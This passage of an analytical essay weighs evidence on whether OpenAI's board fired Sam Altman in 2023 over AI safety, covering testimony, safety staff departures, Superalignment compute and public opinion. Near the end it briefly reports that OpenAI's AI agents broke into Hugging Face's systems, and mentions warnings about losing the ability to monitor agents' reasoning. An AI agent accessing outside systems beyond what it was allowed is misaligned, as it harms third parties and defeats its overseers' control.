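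Heath names four AI safety researchers whom the board considered: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. They may be the same four candidates. Toner testified that Altman had stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock over adding a safety specialist. The people he proposed generally had "more of a commercial startup background".

Altman could have wanted commercial experience on the board without being careless about safety. OpenAI had quickly become a large business, and Toner and Sutskever already knew a great deal about AI risk. He may also have expected a safety specialist to side with his critics. If a new director had joined the four who fired him, making a board of seven, they could have fired him even if one of the four had changed their mind. Two new directors loyal to Altman would have left the four without a majority.

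When Reid Hoffman left, the board likewise lost both an optimist about AI and an experienced investor who might have talked the other directors out of a sudden firing. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* describes him as believing that AI could help people and knowing how to handle management disputes constructively. It contrasts him with directors such as Sutskever, who saw AI as a possible threat to humanity, and argues that the smaller board left Altman vulnerable.

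Another of Toner's complaints was purely about independence. She testified that Altman had suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's election campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

A lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's stalling over adding a safety expert to the board was one of the incidents that led to the firing. She answered that the failure to add "independent members and an AI safety member" had "exacerbated our concerns". No director is known to have come closer, under oath, to saying that a disagreement about safety contributed to the decision. But that disagreement was about who should supervise OpenAI, not how fast it should release its models. McCauley also mentioned independence, and "exacerbated" suggests that the directors already had other concerns.

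### The Anthropic talks

Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, most likely on Saturday, the board and Anthropic discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

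Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but he could not remember for certain whether anyone had argued for the merger. His testimony does not establish who made the first approach, but some news reports went further. Marketing AI Institute wrote that he had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, and that she quickly disputed this on social media.

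OpenAI's lawyers also asked Sutskever about personal connections. They established that Toner and Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link. These connections might explain how the two sides got in touch so quickly, but not why four directors had already voted to fire Altman.

The directors' interest in Anthropic is some evidence that they wanted a more cautious company, because Anthropic presented itself as one. But they also had an urgent practical reason to turn to Anthropic. Brockman had resigned, executives were telling them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Anthropic had leaders who had worked at OpenAI and knew how to run an AI laboratory. OpenAI's charter also commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it instead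 if that project is close to building AGI first.

If the directors had fired Altman to hand OpenAI to a safer rival, they would probably have approached Anthropic before the vote, and there is no good evidence that they did. They had appointed Mira Murati interim CEO and promised a smooth transition, so the proposed merger looks like an improvised response to the crisis. Sutskever's opposition to the merger also counts against the theory, because he was as worried about AI as anyone on the board.

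### The choice of Shear

The appointment of Emmett Shear at first seems to suggest that the directors wanted someone who would slow AI development at OpenAI. He was already known to worry about AI, and that September he had written on X that he favoured slowing its development. If the current speed was 10, he thought, the world should aim for 1 or 2.

However, Shear was not their first choice. They turned to him only after Murati had begun working for Altman's return. They needed someone who had run a technology company, could start at once and would accept a job that most of the staff wanted Altman to have, and few people met these conditions. Shear's views on AI may have made him more attractive to the directors, or more willing to help them, even if disagreement about AI was not why they removed Altman.

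Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim CEO, said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. His views on AI are therefore weak evidence that the board wanted to slow the company down.

### From belief to motive

A director who worries about AI is more likely than other directors to fire a chief executive over safety, but this does not make safety the most likely reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety disputes cause 30% of firings by directors who worry about AI and 5% of firings by other directors. A firing by the worried directors would then be six times as likely to be over safety, but 70% of their firings would still have other causes.

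Metz and colleagues reported that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion, while they wanted to balance growth with AI safety. Their account is evidence of a disagreement with Altman, not just of general beliefs about AI. If it is accurate, at least two directors had a possible motive of the kind the safety-dispute explanation requires. But Metz and colleagues did not name these directors or say that this was why they voted against him, and Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. The directors could have disagreed with Altman about this for months and then fired him for something else.

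Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial shows that a worry about safety can differ from a complaint about the chief executive. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. But she also thought the deployment safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she thought OpenAI's safety checks were improving, their quality probably wasn't what turned her against Altman in autumn 2023.

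People with different backgrounds also shared some of the directors' complaints. Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about not hearing of the launch in advance. She was a witness for Musk, so her account calls for some caution. But she sent Altman a supportive message after the firing, which suggests someone could share this complaint without wanting him gone.

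The strongest evidence of McCauley's motives is her deposition, not her role in effective altruism. Besides the vacant safety seat and the remark about Toner, she agreed that the reasons for the firing included what Altman said about the GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo, and his silence about the India test and the launch of ChatGPT. She said the directors had seen screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo.

Three of the six incidents therefore involve safety reviews. A lawyer named each incident and McCauley mostly just agreed, so we can't tell from her answers how much weight she gave them. In other testimony, reported by Piedmont Exedra, she spoke of "buckets of concerns" that included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. But she has now confirmed under oath that alleged dishonesty about safety reviews contributed to the decision, which her membership of a charity's board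 could not show.

The timing also weakens any argument from the directors' beliefs, because all four had worked with Altman for at least two years without firing him. Sutskever had been a director since OpenAI's early days, D'Angelo and McCauley had joined in 2018, and Toner had joined in 2021. Three people told Metz and colleagues that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first tried to persuade the board to push Altman out. Anthropic denies this. If it did happen, D'Angelo and McCauley, who were already on the board, kept Altman even though the request came from people known for their concern about AI.

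A belief that the directors had held for years may have been necessary for the firing, like the flammable material in Mackie's example of the house fire, but it does not explain why they fired Altman when they did. Several things that changed in 2023 had little to do with anyone's opinion of AI. Three directors left, executives brought complaints to the board, and Altman tried to remove Toner. Bloomberg reports that Sutskever's responsibilities were also reduced in October, reflecting friction with Altman and Brockman. This could have given him a personal grievance.

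The best reply is that the directors' beliefs changed because AI was improving quickly. A director who thought in 2021 that dangerous AI was decades away might have tolerated behaviour that seemed unacceptable once it looked much closer. McCauley's testimony about rising stakes and Sutskever's growing worry about AGI both fit this. Even D'Angelo seems to have changed. Toner testified that D'Angelo took his duties more seriously after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in summer 2022, "because the technology seemed to be advancing".

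This reply is convincing, but it mostly supports the view that safety was at stake, rather than the view that the directors disagreed with Altman about it. Rising stakes would make the directors less tolerant of falsehoods, whether or not they wanted OpenAI to slow down, and more likely to discover them. D'Angelo began asking about the OpenAI Startup Fund after other investors and founders mentioned possible conflicts of interest to him at a dinner, and the directors learned from the resulting emails that Altman owned the fund. If the dinner came after the GPT-4 demonstration, progress in AI may have helped to expose a problem that had nothing to do with safety.

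## What the 2024 departures of safety staff show

People who think the directors fired Altman over AI safety also point to the departures that followed his return. During 2024, many of the employees who worried most about the dangers of advanced AI left OpenAI, and several accused the company of neglecting safety. Their complaints are good evidence that some staff disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, but much weaker evidence of why the directors fired Altman, because only one of the people who left had taken part in that decision.

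### Who left and why

The first departures attracted little attention. William Saunders, a researcher on long-term safety, resigned in February 2024 and gave no reason. Ryan Lowe, another safety researcher, left in March. The governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe followed in April, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That month OpenAI reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

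Kokotajlo did explain why he left. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He told Vox, in remarks that The Decoder quotes, that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

Ilya Sutskever didn't criticise OpenAI when he announced on 14 May that he was leaving. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that he said he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under its existing leaders, including Altman.

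Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with Sutskever, resigned within hours. On 17 May he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied the next day. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes them as saying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They favoured rigorous testing and learning from experience, and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, took this to mean that they preferred testing models under development to theoretical work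 on controlling more powerful ones. If Kahn is right, Leike and Altman disagreed about how to make AI safe, at least by May 2024.

More people left over the following months. Kokotajlo estimated in August that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, Fortune (2024) reported. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and the company disbanded his team. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, though he also thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

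Some of these departures had little to do with discontent. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He said that lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving and that the company's leaders had been committed to investing in it, according to *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал. Counting every departure as evidence against Altman would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

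### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Leike's most concrete complaint was about computing power. He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution to this problem, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" means computing power, which mostly comes from specialised chips.)

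About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to this. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share of the company's regular computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

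The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 5% of its July 2023 computing power each year. If the company's total computing power had doubled annually, it would have been eight times as large in the fourth year as in the first, and the team's share would have fallen to 5% ÷ 8, or about 0.6%.

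After Leike resigned, OpenAI closed the team, which had numbered about 25, and moved its remaining members to other parts of the company. It described this as integrating them more deeply into its research.

The broken promise resembles what the directors complained about, since OpenAI under Altman had said one thing about safety and done another. But OpenAI had made the promise only four months before the firing and had four years to keep it, so the directors could hardly have known that OpenAI would break it.

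### What former staff were free to say

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked a lot of money by criticising it. Vox's Kelsey Piper revealed that the exit agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. The blogger Willison reproduces this passage from Piper's report.

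Kokotajlo refused to sign. He believed this would cost him equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. He promised that people would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed, and said OpenAI had never taken any back, according to the statement in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Later that month the company wrote to at least some former employees, releasing them from the ban on criticism. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. Confidentiality obligations remained, and Kokotajlo said he still couldn't discuss everything he knew.

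Because of these agreements, anyone's silence or friendly farewell from before the change may not show what they thought of OpenAI. Saunders declined to explain his resignation in February, but in June he signed a public letter calling for more freedom to criticise AI companies. Sutskever's warm parting message is also weak evidence that he was satisfied, since he had billions of dollars in OpenAI shares.

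The letter Saunders signed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), had thirteen signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

According to VentureBeat, the signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent organisations. They also asked companies to let employees discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against staff who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. These principles are about how companies should treat employees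 who see a danger, and a person could support all of them without having any opinion on why the board fired Altman.

The exit agreements probably didn't hide much about the board's reasons. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley never held equity that OpenAI could threaten to take away, and both criticised Altman publicly. Sutskever had a lot to lose, but he later had to testify under oath.

### The argument that the departures vindicate the board

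Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that in November 2023 the dispute could perhaps be read as ordinary corporate politics, in which directors resented a powerful founder, but that the resignations of Leike, Kokotajlo and others made that reading harder to accept. On this view, the safety staff had come to the same conclusion as the directors.

This argument has some merit, because the people who left knew OpenAI's safety work far better than any journalist did, and some of them gave up money or influence by leaving. Leike had made the same complaint to directors in March 2023, which makes it more likely that at least one director agreed with him.

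But Lawfare also wrote that the board had said it did not trust Altman to candidly share "safety-relevant information". The board's announcement did not mention information about safety, so Lawfare partly assumed the link between the firing and safety that the departures were supposed to show.

Some of the departing staff's statements also fit a loss of trust better than a disagreement about the speed of AI development. Kokotajlo left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders with AGI. The Decoder quotes another insider who described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". People also accused Altman of acting against his public statements on safety. Toner gave a very similar explanation for her vote. If these departures support any version of the safety claim, it is that the directors thought Altman was dishonest and considered this intolerable because of what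 OpenAI was building.

### Complaints from before and after the firing

The main statements by former staff and people close to them cover different periods, and only what happened before the firing could have influenced the directors:

| Who | What they said | Before or after November 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Safety had come second to products "over the past years" | Mostly before |
| Leike | His team had struggled for computing power "over the past few months" | After |
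| Five of Kahn's sources | The team's problems with computing power got worse after the firing | Mainly after |
| Another of Kahn's sources | Those problems had existed since the team began | Both |
| Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 | He gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders | Probably both |
| Hilton and colleagues | AI companies should protect employees who warn about risks | No particular period |
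| Rosie Campbell, of the AGI Readiness team | OpenAI became less interested in research and more in products between 2021 and 2024 | Both |
| Rosie Campbell | The new directors lacked the old ones' experience of safety | After |

Of Leike's complaints, the first best supports the safety explanation. His March 2023 email shows that he did not invent it after falling out with the company, and Fast Company Middle East also writes that his problems with Altman seem to have started before the firing. But his resignation fourteen months after the email adds little, because we already knew that directors had heard this complaint, and it does not show whether they acted on it.

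The disagreement among Kahn's sources matters more because, if OpenAI had been refusing the team's requests for computing power since July 2023, Sutskever would have had a grievance about safety when he voted to fire Altman. However, none of the known allegations in his memo is about computing power. It would also be odd for directors angry about the refusals to make Murati interim chief executive, since she was reportedly involved in them. They may not have known about her part, but Sutskever, who led the team, probably had some idea who was refusing its requests.

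The failed firing could also have caused some of the departures. Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, and people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that nobody else on it had enough influence to win it computing power. Plausibly, the team had even less success with its requests without Sutskever, and Leike gave up and left. That could have happened whatever the directors' reasons for firing Altman were.

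The loss of the old board was another reason to leave, since Toner and McCauley had been willing to challenge Altman. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell testified at the 2026 trial that she had worried that their replacements lacked safety experience. An employee who relied on the old directors to restrain the company might have lost hope after November 2023 even if those directors had fired Altman purely for lying about money.

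Few of those who left could say what the directors had been thinking. Sutskever is the only one known to have taken part in their discussions, and he did not suggest in his parting message that he had voted to fire Altman over safety. The others could describe the company's attitude to safety, but they had to infer the board's motives. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a June 2024 commentary in Platformer, notes that most employees seemed content under the new board.

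### How much the departures should change our minds

We can weigh the departures in the same way as the board's silence in November 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance of a wave of departures like this one if the directors had fired Altman over safety, and a 60% chance if they had fired him for some other reason. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that safety was the reason should then raise it to

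(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. That is a real change, but a small one.

The figure is as high as 60% because there were good reasons to expect departures anyway. OpenAI had become a large product business, and Altman's firing and reinstatement had divided the staff. Safety-minded employees had also left before without a boardroom crisis. Transformer points out that Paul Christiano, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left around 2021. So people worried about AI sometimes leave OpenAI because they dislike its direction, whether or not its directors share their worries.

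For the departures to raise the chance that safety was the reason for the firing from 30% to 50%, they would have to be about 2.3 times as likely if it was the reason as if it wasn't. If the chance of the departures given a safety motive stays at 80%, the chance without one would have to fall to about 34%. Someone who believes this would need to explain why most of the safety staff would probably have been happy to stay after a firing over, say, lies about money and colleagues.

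The eight departures on Transformer's list are also closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, because the people did not leave independently. Several worked on the same team, with the same shortage of computing power, and Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever's announcement. It would therefore be a mistake to repeat the same calculation for each person, which would raise the chance from 30% to about 81%.

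### Safety staff who wanted Altman back

The employees' letter of November 2023 seems to be evidence against a safety motive. If the directors had fired Altman to protect AI safety, we might expect OpenAI's safety staff to take their side. Yet all but 23 of the 770 employees had signed the letter by the end of that Monday. OpenAI probably had more than 23 safety staff, which would mean that many of them signed.

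Rosie Campbell, one of them, told the jury in 2026 that she had signed only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article.

Her explanation is plausible, because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and Sutskever also signed to save the company. She gave it more than two years later, as a witness called by Musk's lawyers and after leaving OpenAI over the closure of its safety teams. She may therefore have remembered herself as less keen on Altman than she was. But she also testified that Musk's own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, so she was not simply helping him.

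A signature on the letter therefore doesn't show that someone trusted Altman or thought he was careful enough. It also doesn't show what the person believed about the directors' motives. Campbell could have signed for the same reason whether she thought the directors had fired him over safety or over something else.

According to Transformer, four of the eight former employees on its list (Leike, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner) appear not to have signed the letter calling for Altman's return, compared with about 3% of the whole company. This suggests that the employees most worried about AI were less eager to have Altman back. However, Transformer chose the eight because they had left, and people who distrusted Altman were presumably more likely to leave.

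Leike's position shows how little can be inferred from any of this. He did not sign the letter, but he called on the board to resign. He may have agreed with the directors about safety but thought they had handled the firing terribly, or he may have seen no sign that they were acting on the concerns he had raised. It would be a little surprising for the head of a safety team to ask the directors to resign if he had known they were defending his own cause.

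Campbell herself stayed until late 2024, when OpenAI told her it was dissolving the AGI Readiness team. (The Mendocino Voice suggests that the Superalignment team closed at the same time, but OpenAI had closed it in May.) She could have looked for another job at the company but saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. About half her team left too. She clearly left because OpenAI dissolved her team, which happened nearly a year after the firing.

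### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's quarrels with its safety staff continued. In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the incident.

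OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say exactly what they had done.

The three researchers disputed OpenAI's reasons for firing them. Korbak said the company had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, as he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing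 an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

In a joint letter on 8 October, the dismissed safety team members also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

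The dismissals of these researchers are little evidence of why the board fired Altman, although in both cases an organisation cited trust while others suspected that the real issue was safety. The company Altman runs dismissed the researchers, not the four directors who fired him, and it did so almost three years later in a dispute about an incident that nobody could have foreseen in 2023. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for raising safety concerns in 2026, which would be a serious charge against its present leaders. But such punishment would be about as likely whether the directors had fired Altman over the speed of AI development, false statements about safety reviews or lies about something else.

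## How the safety explanation spread and shaped public opinion

Many people decided that AI safety was behind the firing before the directors had explained their decision in any detail. Journalists had found tension at OpenAI over how fast to release products, and the board offered no competing explanation. Altman's allies and his critics then both repeated the safety explanation, for opposite reasons. No known poll measured public beliefs about why the board fired him, so it is hard to tell how many people accepted that explanation.

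### The first reports

The timestamps in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* show that the safety explanation appeared within hours of the firing. The board announced the firing early on Friday afternoon, California time, and the outlet published its story about a split over safety at 7:13 that evening. Almost 16 hours later, it published a briefing on the memo in which Brad Lightcap blamed a breakdown in communication.

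The Friday story was headlined "Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'". The headline put the disagreement before the firing without stating that one caused the other, a distinction readers could easily miss. The reporters had a transcript of the meeting at which employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a coup. They wrote that some employees inferred from a colleague's question that Sutskever might have thought Altman was moving too quickly.

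Other reports that weekend had better sources. Bloomberg cited an anonymous person with direct knowledge of events, who described clashes between Altman and the board. Lichtenberg and Ivanova also cite Kevin Roose, whose contacts among OpenAI's current and former staff thought Altman and Brockman were sometimes "too aggressive" about launching products, and say that the technology journalist Kara Swisher had similar sources. As Lichtenberg and Ivanova relay these accounts, people at OpenAI disagreed about speed, but still nobody said that a director had voted to fire Altman for that reason.

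Swisher and Alex Heath, then at The Verge, thought that opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit had come to a head at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where he announced customised versions of ChatGPT. The conference might have hardened someone's opinion of Altman, but it cannot have started the effort to remove him, because executives had brought most of their complaints to the directors in October.

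The labels "accelerationist" and "doomer" made the story easier to tell but didn't fit the people involved well. Lichtenberg and Ivanova called Elon Musk the leading doomer, although he had founded his own AI company that year. They put Altman among the accelerationists but noted that he said he understood the doomers' concerns. They presented the whole theory as a possibility.

The board's silence left room for theories like this. Six days after the firing, an Associated Press article in Fortune, *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), still called it "mostly unexplained". The board's accusation about Altman's candour naturally led people to ask what he had lied about, and the directors would not say. But anyone could look up the directors' careers and opinions and find that several of them worried about AI.

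Some writers soon dropped the early reporters' caution. *Botched Comms About Altman's Departure from OpenAI* (2023), a blog post from the day after the firing, said the board's statement cited "safety concerns tied to rapid expansion of commercial offerings", but the statement contains no such phrase. The following Monday, PR Daily's *Lessons from OpenAI’s botched Friday news dump*, an article about how poorly the board had explained itself, attributed the decision to "still-vague AI governance concerns" and Altman's commercial push.

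The safety explanation even reached children. Time for Kids' *Tech Industry Shake-Up* said the firing "was over a debate about how to safely build artificial intelligence", though a few lines later it said only that the directors "may have" fired Altman over AI's risks.

### Why both sides repeated it

Altman's advisers began to argue publicly for his return while the board stayed quiet. One adviser, Chris Lehane, a crisis communications specialist, urged Altman to campaign aggressively on social media. Farrow and Marantz write that Lehane has insisted the firing was a coup by rogue effective altruists. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, passed criticism of the board to Swisher, though this does not show that her reports about OpenAI's speed came from Altman's side.

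Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness". Hoffman had no inside knowledge of the vote. He was phoning around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence, such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and he found nothing. He was probably guessing at another explanation after ruling those out. But a search for one serious offence would not have turned up a long series of smaller deceptions.

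The story was useful to Altman's allies because portraying the directors as zealots drew attention away from whether he had misled them. It was also a good time to blame effective altruists, since a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) reports that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote of an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", in a sentence that began with "if". ("Decel" is a mocking name for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

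OpenAI's critics gave nearly the same account but sided with the board. They said a cautious board had tried to restrain the company and had lost to financial interests. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that the nonprofit board was now "entirely subordinate to Altman", who was in turn subordinate to the investors who had restored him. *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Marcus felt "sick to his stomach" at the investors' efforts.

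The critics had a point about investors' power, but their best evidence came from Altman's return and didn't explain why the board had fired him. Investors and employees would have overpowered the directors just as thoroughly if the directors had fired him for lying about money.

Some effective altruists also assumed that the board had fired Altman over safety. In online discussions that weekend, one said he was glad about the firing if the board had thought Altman was taking OpenAI in an unsafe direction. Others were dismayed, and one begged anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to reconsider.

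The two sides' agreement that safety was the motive is much weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is. Each side had its own use for the claim, and hardly anyone on either side had heard the directors' discussions. We can learn a lot from their statements about how people in the industry already saw the conflict over AI, but very little about the vote.

### The reputation of effective altruism

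Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the crisis, but thought it "a safe bet" that the movement would become even less popular. The Wall Street Journal said in a headline that week that the firing showed the movement's influence. *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, an entry in Know Your Meme's catalogue of online jokes, links to an explainer about the divide between effective altruism and effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), whose supporters want to develop AI as fast as possible.

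The public probably did not think much worse of effective altruism, because hardly anyone had heard of it. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024 for *Pulse 2024*. About 12% claimed to know the term, but 8% also claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When people had to explain what effective altruism was, the estimated share who knew it fell to between 1% and 2%. *Pulse 2024* found no reliable rise in awareness since the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022, so the firing does not seem to have made the movement much better known.

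Among the few people who did know of effective altruism, FTX seems to have hurt the movement's reputation more than OpenAI did. Nine people mentioned FTX when they explained effective altruism, and all nine felt negatively about it. They made up more than half of those who clearly knew what the movement was and had a negative view of it. The researchers did not report a similar group who mentioned OpenAI.

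Rethink Priorities repeated the survey with about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. Of those who knew of effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower than those who had not. Both surveys took place after the firing, so they cannot show how opinion changed because of it. Very few respondents knew of the movement (only 39 met the stricter test in 2024), so the percentages are also uncertain.

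We also can't learn much from national surveys about Silicon Valley, where the movement's reputation affects who gets jobs, funding and board seats. The evidence of damage there is mostly commentary from the week of the firing. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that effective altruists' average satisfaction with their own community fell slightly, from 6.99 out of 10 in late 2022 to 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024. But the survey was not about OpenAI, and the community had spent most of the year between the two measurements dealing with the aftermath of FTX's collapse.

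### Investors and regulation

No known survey measured what investors thought of nonprofit control before and after the firing, but several prominent investors criticised the board. Ron Conway called its actions irresponsible, and Daniel Loeb, whose hedge fund owned Microsoft shares, said OpenAI had "stunningly poor governance". Microsoft's share price fell by nearly 3% after the firing, then rose by more than 2% to a record high after the company offered Altman a job. These movements suggest that investors valued Altman, but they don't show why investors thought the board had fired him.

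An investor would dislike nonprofit control whatever the directors' reasons were, because four people had nearly destroyed a company worth about $80 billion without consulting its owners. But the safety explanation made nonprofit control look worse, because a board that would wreck the company to slow down AI was a risk specific to that structure. An investor who believed the directors' account could see the firing as an ordinary business risk, since any company's board might fire a chief executive for lying.

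Opinion polls give better evidence about regulation, though the best one comes from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for tighter rules on AI. AIPI's *New Poll* surveyed 1,238 registered US voters online on 29 and 30 November 2023. It found that 59% thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, while 13% thought it reduced the need.

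AIPI reported a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.8 points, so AIPI probably widened it to account for weighting. The 46-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling error under either margin. The wording is a bigger concern, because the word "chaos" encourages people to favor more control.

The result also does not show that voters accepted the safety explanation. Someone could want regulation because a cautious board had lost to investors, because a chief executive had misled his directors, or because a powerful company had nearly collapsed in a weekend. AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, concluded that the country could not rely on private industry to govern AI, but all three reasons support that conclusion about equally well.

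The same poll described effective accelerationists to voters as people who want to do everything possible to speed up AI and think the benefits outweigh the risks. Only 13% viewed them favourably, while 65% viewed them unfavourably. Many voters might therefore have sided with the board if they had seen the firing as a fight between people who wanted to speed up AI and people who wanted to slow it down. However, AIPI's published findings contain no matching question about effective altruists, and a less one-sided description of accelerationists might have produced a different answer.

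Later polls measured opinions of OpenAI and Altman, not of the firing. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, AIPI told Americans about the closure and then asked their opinion of the company, which was unfavourable for 52%. For *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), Verasight surveyed 2,000 US adults from 21 to 23 April 2026. About 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably, while 31% did not know who he was. By then people had many reasons besides the firing to like or dislike him, including ChatGPT and the coming trial.

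One of the first official responses was about competition and had little to do with AI safety. On 8 December 2023, Britain's competition regulator began a preliminary inquiry into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, where Microsoft had just gained a board observer.

### Press coverage and social media

Researchers have better measurements of how much attention the firing attracted than of what people concluded from it. According to the GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*, the firing produced the largest burst of cable television coverage of OpenAI or Altman in a year. Business channels mentioned them more than general news channels did, although Fox Business and CNN were almost level. The project counted mentions but did not classify the explanations presenters gave.

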